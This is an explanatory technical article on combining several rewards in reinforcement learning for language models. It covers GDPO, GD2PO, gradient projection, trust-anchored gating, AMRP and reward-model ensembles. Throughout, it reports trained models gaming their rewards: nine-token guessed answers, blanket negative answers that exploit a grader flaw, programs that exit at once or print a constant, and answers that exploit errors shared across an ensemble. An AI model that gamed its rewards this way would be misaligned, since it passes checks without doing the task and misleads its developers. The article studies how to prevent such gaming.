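A gate requires the developer to decide which reward comes first. When neither has priority, GDPO still adds opposing advantages together, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this just weights the rewards implicitly. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead removes the answers on which the rewards conflict.

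The strict version of GD2PO calculates the separate advantages as GDPO does, then discards any answer with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. A milder version measures how much of the signal survives addition. For two equally weighted rewards, this is

consistency = |A₁ + A₂| / (|A₁| + |A₂|)

Advantages of +1.5 and −0.5 give a consistency of 0.5. The milder version keeps an answer only if its consistency is above a threshold, which was 0.8 in several of the main tests. Both versions scale down the update for each prompt according to the share of answers they discard.

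In the medicine example, both the strict filter and the milder one would discard all four answers, since even B has a consistency of only 0.48. The policy would learn nothing from the prompt. With GD2PO, the policy learns from such prompts only once it produces an answer that is above average on both usefulness and caution, so the method doesn't find a balance between the two.

An answer like that may still be bad. Suppose the group also contained E, the fluent answer that got the drug interaction wrong but scored 0.95 with both judges. The strict filter would keep E, which is above both judges' averages, and B, which would now be slightly below both. Training would then push the policy towards E and away from B.

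Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, with one reward for correctness and another for longer reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 62.9% accuracy with the strict filter and 61.6% with GDPO. The standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points for the strict filter and 2.0 for GDPO, so the difference could be due to chance. When they added a third reward for format, the milder filter gave the highest accuracy on all three models tested, which makes sense because judges all agree less often when there are more of them.

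In another experiment, models were trained on helpfulness and safety. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two scores averaged 5.70 with the strict filter, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.43 with GRPO. The same reward models provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the result can't rule out reward hacking.

### Adjusting conflicting gradients

Another approach compares how each reward would change the model's parameters. For each reward, the training algorithm can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction of parameter change that raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when a small step along one would lower the other's reward.

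Imagine a model with only two parameters. The first reward has the gradient (1, 0) and the second (−3, 4). Adding them gives (−2, 4), which raises the second reward but lowers the first, because the second gradient is larger. A common remedy, called PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂

and likewise for g₂. Here g₁ · g₂ is the dot product, which is negative when the gradients conflict. The new gradients are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 4), and their sum, (0.64, 4.48), raises both rewards. If the first reward has priority, the developer can leave its gradient intact and change only the second, which gives (1, 4). The method discards the part of a gradient that would have helped one reward at the other's expense. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses it to train AI agents, cautions that it doesn't guarantee steady improvement, since real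 updates are larger than the tiny steps in the theory and rely on noisy estimates.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts gradients without using reward models. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer in a pair can differ between objectives. Training directly on preferences avoids having to match the scales of two reward models, but it discards information about how much better the preferred answer was.

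Chen and colleagues start from the weighted sum of the gradients, then look for a nearby direction that does more for whichever objective would improve least. This correction is itself a mixture of the gradients, and it can give a large weight to an objective that the developer considers minor. Their method therefore caps each objective's weight in the mixture at the weight the developer gave it. For example, if a developer chose 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, and the correction used 0.3 and 0.7, the cap would lower brevity's weight in the correction to 0.2 and leave quality's at 0.3.

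The first test of the new method used about 93,000 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the objectives for quality and brevity favoured opposite answers. No update can satisfy both objectives on such a pair, so any joint improvement depends on the rest of the batch. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, two comparison methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, whereas the new method improved both. This test measured how well the models distinguished the better summary from the worse in new pairs. In a separate test of quality and faithfulness, judge models scored summaries written by the trained models, and the new method again gave better trade-offs.

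The safety results were less clear. GPT-5.1 compared answers from the new method with those from the other two, across four models, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the new method won more than half the time in five of the eight comparisons, and its win rates across all eight ranged from 47% to 71%. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the new method's answers were slightly less harmless than the others' but much more helpful. A developer who chose those weights to put safety first might not want to give up harmlessness for helpfulness.

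### How much do conflicting gradients explain?

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GDPO and the strict version of GD2PO nearly tied: both scored 5.17 on helpfulness, and they scored 6.44 and 6.46 on harmlessness. The paper's own method, which adjusts gradients, scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on harmlessness. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same reward models produced both the training and test scores.

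Little of this gain came from resolving conflicts. ORPG also reduces differences in size between gradients that already agree, so that the larger one has less influence on the update. Removing this feature lowered helpfulness by 0.38 points, while removing the conflict rule lowered it by only 0.03. Gradients rarely conflicted during training, but Liu and colleagues found disagreement over individual answers throughout their helpfulness and safety training. Both findings can be true because a gradient averages over many answers, which can hide opposing effects on some of them.

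On mathematics with a 4,000-token target, GRPO, GDPO and GD2PO all cut the model's average accuracy from about 65.6% to between 59% and 61%. ORPG reached 66.7%, with answers 19% shorter than the original model's. But ORPG compared lengths only among correct answers, much as NVIDIA's gate did, while the other three methods also rewarded short wrong answers. ORPG would still have scored about 65.5% without its conflict rule, so restricting the length reward to correct answers may explain much of its lead.

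In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) also found that rewards can interfere without strong gradient conflict. They trained three small models to give accurate, concise and clear answers to mathematics problems, using their own method and nine others, four of which work on gradients. In 19 of 30 runs, one reward fell substantially from its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy. The largest drop, 42 percentage points, came from a gradient method called MGDA. They did not test PCGrad or Chen and colleagues' method. Two of the three models, both Qwen2.5, accounted for 18 of the 19 cases.

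They derive a rule for when training on a combined score improves a particular reward. For a small step,

change in reward ≈ step size × covariance(reward, combined score)

The covariance between the combined score and an individual reward is positive if answers that score highly on one also tend to score highly on the other. In the medicine example, if the policy gives the four answers equally often, the equal-weight sum has a covariance of +0.0097 with usefulness and −0.0080 with caution. Training on the sum therefore makes the answers more useful and less cautious. Both improve only if the weight on caution is between about 1.12 and 1.13 times the weight on usefulness.

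GDPO's standardisation is equivalent to a relative weight of 1.13 here, just inside this range. With two equally weighted rewards, the covariance of each reward with GDPO's sum is proportional to 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, so the covariance is never negative. But ρ is about −0.995 in this example, so both rewards barely improve. The rule also applies to only one small step. In NVIDIA's mathematics test, correctness fell early even under GDPO, perhaps because training the model to shorten answers to easy problems also shortened its answers to hard ones.

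Lu and Jiang likewise saw accuracy fall from its peak when the covariance between accuracy and the combined score was almost never negative. Their method raises a reward's weight whenever that reward's covariance with the combined score drops below a target. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, final accuracy was 44% with their method and 36% with a plain weighted sum, though their method made responses somewhat less concise. Training the same model on accuracy alone gave 54%.

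## Correct answers and short answers: when one judge is easier to please

In Lu and Jiang's experiments, whenever one reward rose while another fell, accuracy was the one that fell. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a correct answer is harder to produce than a short one, and most rules that treat the two judges alike favour whatever is easier. They prove this for a small mathematical model, test it on language models, and propose a gate as the remedy. In several of their tests, the AND rule, which rewards only answers that satisfy both judges, failed as badly as a plain average.

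### An easy judge and a hard one

In the model, two judges each give a score of 0 or 1. The hard judge checks what the developers mainly want, such as correctness, and the easy judge checks something extra, such as brevity. For a given prompt, the policy can do one of three things:

- A shortcut always satisfies the easy judge. With probability η (eta), it satisfies the hard judge too.
- A serious attempt satisfies both judges with probability η. Failing that, it satisfies the hard judge alone with probability ρ (rho).
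- A useless answer satisfies neither judge.

So η is the chance of joint success, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds at the hard task when joint success doesn't happen. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a serious attempt satisfies both judges 10% of the time, the hard judge alone 81% of the time, and neither judge 9% of the time. It is correct 91% of the time, compared with 10% for the shortcut. The average rewards are:

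| Combination rule | Shortcut | Serious attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | **0.55** | 0.505 |
| AND (lowest score) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate | 0.10 | **0.505** |

The gate here pays 1 for joint success, 0.5 for satisfying only the hard judge, and nothing otherwise.

Under the average, the shortcut wins because it never comes away with nothing. It collects at least half a point every time, while the serious attempt gets zero in the 9% of cases where it fails. The gap between them is

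(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for satisfying one judge)

which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 here. On a harder task with ρ = 0.1, the gap would be nine times as large.

### Why symmetric rules favour the shortcut

A combination rule is symmetric if swapping the two judges' scores leaves the reward unchanged. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about symmetric rules under which a higher score never lowers the reward, and satisfying one judge gives a higher reward than satisfying neither. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO training with such a rule ends with the policy always taking the shortcut, even if it mostly made serious attempts at first. The theorem is about the average update at each step and ignores random variation between groups of answers.

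The proof uses one imagined coin flip to determine joint success for both actions. If the flip gives joint success, both earn the same reward. If not, the shortcut earns the reward for satisfying one judge, while the serious attempt earns it with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. The shortcut's reward is therefore never lower and is sometimes higher. An answer's GRPO advantage rises with its own reward, so the shortcut also has the higher average advantage, and the useless answer has the lowest.

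Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the useless answer's average advantage must be negative and the shortcut's positive. The odds of the shortcut over the useless answer therefore keep rising until useless answers disappear. The average advantages of the two remaining actions must still balance, which makes the serious attempt's negative, and its probability falls until it disappears too.

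Serious attempts can become more common before they decline, because GRPO reinforces an action more strongly when the policy uses it often. In one calculation, with the values of η and ρ above, the policy started with 45% serious attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% useless answers. The share of serious attempts rose at first, but the shortcut then replaced them and reached 99% after 10,235 updates. Li and colleagues trained their language models for far less time, only 500 steps. However, difficult problems have a much lower ρ, which makes training favour the shortcut more strongly.

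Taking the shortcut counts as reward hacking only if the developers would have preferred serious attempts. If they care about correctness nine times as much as brevity, a serious attempt is worth 0.83 on average and the shortcut 0.19, so taking the shortcut is clearly a bad outcome. If they value the two equally, the average of the two scores is their true standard, and the shortcut is the better choice.

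### The brevity test

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The hard judge checked the final answer, and the easy judge gave a point to any answer under 200 tokens. They measured accuracy mainly by pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct. The results for the larger model were:

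| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| AND rule | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

A nine-token answer has room for the answer template and a guessed number, but not for any working. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the sum of the two rewards simply answered 1, while the model trained with the gate worked through the problem and correctly answered 4. The larger model's pass@4 was 0.220, barely above its single-try accuracy of 0.207, so it must have given much the same guess each time.

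With the gate, answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, at a cost of about 5 percentage points in pass@4. The formula for two judges is

reward = hard score × (1 + λ × easy score) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much joint success adds. Li and colleagues call the method trust-anchored gating, and the judge that controls the gate is the anchor. They prove that in their model it leads the policy to serious attempts from any starting point, as long as λ and ρ are above zero. With λ = 1, the formula gives exactly half the reward that NVIDIA's gate gave in its GDPO experiments, and GRPO's standardisation removes that difference. The new contributions are the proof and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

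### Why demanding both approvals failed

The theorem does not cover the AND rule, because that rule gives no reward for satisfying only one judge. But in the model, the AND rule gives the shortcut and the serious attempt the same average reward, so it doesn't favor serious attempts either. A short guess that happens to be correct satisfies both judges, and a correct 300-token answer gets no more reward than a wrong one.

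GRPO makes this worse by comparing answers with each other. Suppose it samples eight answers to one problem. One is short and happens to be right, two are long and correct, three are short and wrong, and two are long and wrong. Their advantages are:

| Answers | Average | AND rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct (1) | +1.88 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Long and correct (2) | +0.21 | −0.38 | +0.71 |
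| Short and wrong (3) | +0.21 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| Long and wrong (2) | −1.46 | −0.38 | −0.71 |

The AND rule strongly reinforces the lucky guess and makes the two full solutions less probable. The average reinforces wrong guesses as much as full solutions. All three rules reward the lucky guess, but only the gate both reinforces the full solutions and discourages wrong guesses.

The average and the AND rule produced the same nine-token answers for different reasons. Under the average, guessing earned a higher reward. In the single-try results for the 4-billion-parameter model, the guessing policy averaged about 0.60, while the policy trained with the gate would have averaged 0.57. Under the AND rule, the gate's policy would have earned a higher reward, since 33.2% of its answers were both correct and short, against 20.5% for the policy trained on the AND rule itself. Training on the AND rule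 got stuck before finding a policy that good.

A policy can stay stuck on short answers even after the reward for brevity is gone. Li and colleagues adapted constrained RLHF to require that at least half the answers be short. The reward was correctness plus a changing weight times brevity, and once more than half the answers met the length limit, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps. The policy trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run but still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. Presumably, the groups contained almost nothing except guesses by the time the weight reached zero, so training had no full solutions to reinforce.

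The token limit probably encouraged guessing. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 497 tokens, close to the 512-token limit, and only 4.9% were correct. Bare guesses were eventually correct about 20% of the time, so at first guessing may have produced more correct answers as well as shorter ones.

Models with higher token limits did better. Two Llama models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, with brevity defined as under 128 tokens. Under the AND rule, both learned to reason briefly and got between 55% and 62% of answers right. They scored 66% and 63% with the gate, and both scored 77% when rewarded for correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 4,096 tokens scored 71% with correctness alone, 66% with the gate and 58% with the average. The brevity reward still reduced accuracy in these runs, but the near-total collapse depended on the model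 and the limits.

The gate's guarantee also assumes that shortcuts and serious attempts achieve joint success equally often, which may not hold for brevity. A bare guess is always short, so it achieves joint success whenever it is right, while a full solution may never be short enough. If guesses were right 20% of the time and long solutions 30% of the time, the average reward under the gate with λ = 1 would be 0.20 for guessing and 0.15 for solving. Lowering λ to 0.25 would raise the reward for solving to 0.24, above the reward for guessing.

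Li and colleagues saw no such collapse when they varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller Qwen model. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. But with λ = 1, 39% of the model's answers were short and wrong, up from about 7% with correctness alone, so the gate did not remove the incentive to cut working short.

### Extra rewards that conflict with correctness

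An answer can be both short and correct. In two other tests, however, Li and colleagues chose an extra reward that a correct answer could rarely or never earn. One test gave a point whenever the final answer was a negative number, to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer.

| Training reward | 1.7B pass@4 | 1.7B negative answers | 4B pass@4 | 4B negative answers |
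|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Average | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
| AND rule | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 negative | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Gate | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The AND rule could reward an answer only on the few problems whose solution was negative, so the smaller model learned more slowly. The larger model learned to give negative answers to most problems, including those with positive solutions, because the rule gives no reward for either a wrong negative answer or a correct positive one.

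The other test used programming problems. The hard judge ran a set of tests on each program, and the easy judge gave a point to any program that finished within 3 milliseconds, which was too fast for any correct program in the evaluation. When the two judges' scores were averaged, the smaller model learned to write programs that exited almost at once. It solved none of the 185 test problems in four tries each, a pass@4 of 0, while the larger model's pass@4 was 0.108. With the gate, the smaller model scored 0.335 and the larger model 0.585, about the same as with correctness alone.

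A looser limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could meet, did less damage but still cut pass@4 from 0.325 to 0.096 in the smaller model and from 0.593 to 0.350 in the larger one. The gate preserved accuracy and reduced average running time by 11–14%. In one case, the model trained with the gate replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data, while the model trained on the average printed a constant without reading the input. Li and colleagues did not report results for the AND rule on programs.

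### Why a small weight is not a safe weight

Giving the extra reward a weight of only 0.1 solved the problem for the larger model in the negative-answer test, but not for the smaller model, and it failed for both models in the brevity test. When Li and colleagues tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model in the negative-answer test, lower weights only delayed the collapse.

GRPO's standardisation explains why even a small weight on the shortcut can have a large effect. Suppose none of eight sampled answers to a hard problem is correct, but three are negative. Those three each earn a reward of 0.1 and an advantage of +1.29, while the other five earn 0 and an advantage of −0.77. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages, since GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards. The weight matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. In the mathematical model,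 when ρ is 0.2 or less, GRPO eventually favours the shortcut at every relative weight Li and colleagues examined, down to one-thousandth.

Omitting the division would restore the weight's influence. In the model, the serious attempt then wins whenever the easy judge's relative weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested GRPO without the division only with equal weights, and it collapsed, so they don't show whether it would work with a small weight on the easy judge. They also tried standardising each reward separately, as GDPO does, but without GDPO's final batch-wide step. This version collapsed in both mathematics tests and both program tests.

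Collapse can also come late in training. When the 30-billion-parameter model trained on the average of correctness and negative answers, its accuracy for most of the run matched that of the model trained on correctness alone, but then it fell to 4.4%. A shorter test run would have missed the collapse.

### Choosing which judge to trust

Li and colleagues choose the gate's anchor by training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy has moved from the starting model. The reward that causes the least drift becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward that is easy to exploit should change the model more, because shortcuts tend to produce answers the original model almost never gave, such as a nine-token reply to a difficult problem.

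Li and colleagues measure drift by KL divergence, which depends on which model the answers are sampled from. Suppose 5% of the trained model's answers are of a kind that the original gave once in a million, and the rest are unchanged. If we sample from the original model, we almost never see the new answers, and the divergence cannot exceed 0.052 however strange they are. If we sample from the trained model, we see them one time in 20, and the divergence is at least 0.49. Li and colleagues therefore sample from the trained model, and divide the divergence by the number of tokens so that nine-token and 300-token answers are comparable.

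This procedure picked correctness in all eight comparisons on the two Qwen models. The extra reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift. Using the opposite direction would have led to the wrong choice in the brevity test on the larger model, where it gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee a sound judge. In their mathematical model, a policy trained on one reward for long enough always takes the action that reward scores highest, and the drift then depends only on how rare that action was at first. The procedure therefore picks the judge whose preferred behaviour was already common. It picks correctness when the model already tries to solve problems, but it might also pick flattery, since a chat model that already flatters its users would not have to change much to earn that reward.

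The method also requires at least one judge without a rare shortcut, and one extra training run for each judge. It assumes that a single goal has priority, which is reasonable for correctness and brevity but less so for helpfulness and safety. The proofs cover only two judges with yes-or-no scores, though Li and colleagues tested three at once, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. On the larger model, single-try accuracy was 45% with the gate, 50% with correctness alone, and 2% with an equal-weight sum.

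### Giving more weight to the reward that lags

A gate fixes the order of priority before training starts. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead change the reward weights during training. (They are not the OpenAI researchers who described safe completions.) They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and acceptable length.

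Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards rose by a combined 0.696, about four times the drop in the accuracy reward. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earned two points out of three.

The length limit was generous. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens got full credit for length, and the credit then fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, the most the model could write. But an answer cut off at that maximum usually also lost its format point, because it lacked the closing tags. Two of the three rewards therefore penalised the same fault, which helps explain why the policy stopped writing long solutions.

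Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), multiplies three factors to set each reward's weight. With its default settings for mathematics, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the factors are:

- shortfall = ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all the rewards − this reward)))
- volatility = 1 + (this reward's standard deviation / this reward's average)
- stagnation = ln(1 + e^(−5 × recent change in this reward))

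AMRP then scales the weights so that they average 1. It gives a reward more weight if that reward is lower than the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 and the other two rewards 0.9, all with a standard deviation of 0.3 and no recent change. Accuracy gets a weight of 2.84 and the others 0.08 each. A neat wrong answer then earns 0.16, down from 2, and a correct answer that earns neither of the other rewards gets 2.84, up from 1.

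These are the average results on three sets of mathematics problems, as percentages:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight on fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights made the model worse at mathematics, while AMRP made it better. But about 30% of AMRP's answers broke the required format, compared with 6% under equal weights. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets, 57% of AMRP's answers did. This is a serious problem if a program has to read the answers, and the earlier method in the third row may be a better compromise. AMRP also has a lower simple average of the three scores than equal weights, 66.8 against 75.4. It is the better choice only if accuracy matters more than the other two scores, a priority that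 equal weighting does not include.

The trade-off was much milder for DeepSeek-Math-7B, which initially had little ability to follow the format. Equal weights raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6% with almost no loss of format compliance. With equal weights, the Qwen model avoided most of the accuracy loss seen under GRPO when it was trained with GDPO (52.5% accuracy) or PPO (54.3%). AMRP improved these results by 4.7 and 3.5 points, respectively. These are single runs, and AIME contributed only 30 distinct problems, so the smaller differences could be chance.

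Yuan and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained models to answer questions with citations. On one dataset, weighting correctness and citation quality equally raised a Llama model's citation score from 39 to 72 but lowered its correctness score from 22 to 15. With AMRP, the citation score was 77 and the correctness score was 65. In one example of the failure, the sources named Rob Davies, the person the question asked for, but the model instead wrote a well-cited description of the government department involved.

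AMRP cannot distinguish a difficult goal from a useless one, because both start with low scores. Before training in the negative-answer test, 6.8% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were correct and 0.7% were negative. At those rates, AMRP would initially weight negative answers about three times as heavily as correct ones. It would shift weight back to correctness as negative answers became common, but the constraint experiment suggests that this shift could come too late. Yuan and colleagues caution that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are sound.

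### A five-part reward in practice

Developers often combine more than two or three rewards. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which also reported the failed GDPO variants, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts: credit for matching the reference answer and for using words that appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for badly formed search commands.

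At step 500, about 26.8% of the model's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000, this had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to around 0.50 and about 88% of answers appeared to be supported by the retrieved text. At step 1,302, the run collapsed as answers grew too long and hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so he blamed the reward's structure.

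His remedy was a gradual gate:

reward = F + F × S(F) × (the other four parts)

Here F, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference, and S(F) = 1 / (1 + e^−F). The multiplier on the other parts is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a perfect one. A partly correct answer therefore gets some credit for good searching, which it would not get from a yes-or-no gate. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is completely wrong, the multiplier is nearly always 0 and the model learns nothing from the other parts. The multiplier also applies to the penalties, so a completely wrong answer is penalized no more after ten pointless searches than after one.

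When the extra rewards were removed, leaving only the reward for matching the reference, the model searched excessively and training collapsed by about step 600. Verma suggests that having several different rewards preserves some learning signal when one of them stops improving. In a separate comparison, summing the rewards without the gate kept training going but performed worse than the gated reward.

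The case is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. It comes from individual runs, and two evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference he could not explain. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000.

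## Reward-model ensembles: several judges of the same quality

The judges in a reward-model ensemble all predict the same thing, such as which answer people would prefer, so disagreement between them is a sign of error. Judges with different criteria, such as correctness and brevity, can disagree without either being wrong. Developers use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning that the policy may be exploiting one model's mistakes. They get no warning when all the models make the same mistake, and experiments since 2023 have found that training leads policies to exploit these shared mistakes too.

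### Averages, minimums and penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

- mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- minimum = the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. The minimum is the same formula as the AND rule. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

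| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fools one model | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 4.6 | 1.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Fools all five | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | **2.00** | **1.90** | **2.00** |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound one, because that model's large error outweighs the other four models' low scores. The other two rules rank the sound answer higher. All three rules give their highest score to the answer that every model overrates, and the penalty doesn't help there because the models' scores agree.

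Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to share a common zero, because a model that scored three points below the rest would always set the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the scores of the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. Suppose the true reward could be any of the five scores, with equal probability. An imaginary opponent may shift probability towards the low scores, but pays a price for moving away from equal probabilities. The reward that survives this opponent is

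cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where β is the price. If β is very large, the opponent changes nothing and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the weight of the KL penalty, which leaves no λ to tune.

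The scores of the answer that fools one model are far from a bell curve. With β = 1, the full formula gives it 0.56, while the penalised mean gives −0.25, which is below every individual score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members' scores could justify such a low figure. They still recommend the penalised mean for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

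### How much a second judge helps

Suppose two judges each wrongly approve a bad answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both approve it 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both approve it 10% of the time, and the second judge adds nothing. Between these extremes, the chance that both approve a bad answer is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Out of 1,000 bad answers, the number that pass both judges is:

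| Correlation between errors | Bad answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even if two independent judges both approve only ten in 1,000 bad answers, those ten can matter, because training can find and reinforce them. If a policy produces 100 bad answers, there is a 63% chance that both judges approve at least one. Training then makes that answer and others like it more probable. Adding the second judge makes these answers ten times rarer, which delays their discovery but doesn't prevent it.

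Averaging has a similar limit. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%. Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is about 1.7 for these five.

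Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a search can exploit the error that remains. Suppose a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average error has variance v and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the winning score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. For the five judges above, with σ = 1, this limit is 2.0 for 32 answers and 2.9 for 1,000, compared with 2.6 and 3.7 for a single judge. The ensemble lowers the limit, but generating more answers raises it. The result doesn't fully cover reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to its judges and may move to answers on which their errors are larger.

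### Two tests from 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard because human ratings would have been expensive. It labelled pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, and the team trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five had the same pretraining and data, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In a second version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

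The first experiment used the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. The ensemble raised the final score on the true standard by about 30% over a single small model with clean labels, and by 70–75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the true score falls, but using the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

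With PPO, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was added. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited its final performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. This suggests that the policy trained on the plain mean was finding answers that some of the models scored too highly. The penalised runs used λ = 0.1, whereas Hahami and colleagues' formula would set λ to 50 for a KL weight of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may be compensating for poor estimates of uncertainty.

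The experiment could not detect errors that the small models shared with the large one. If the large model overrated long answers, for example, that preference counted as part of the true standard.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human-labelled datasets and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of models with different pretraining to ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning.

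The 25 models were about equally accurate on new examples from the original data. But when two of the largest models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one only 40% of the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed 57% of the time.

The next table shows how well ensembles worked on the summaries, as scored by a larger reward model. The first column of results gives the share of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model. The second gives the average score after reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty, using medium-sized reward models.

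| Reward | Win rate, best of 64 | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.43 |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 1.56 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 2.04 |

How the ensemble combined its members' scores mattered less than which members it had. When the members had different pretraining, the win rate was 88.3% with the minimum score, slightly lower than with the mean.

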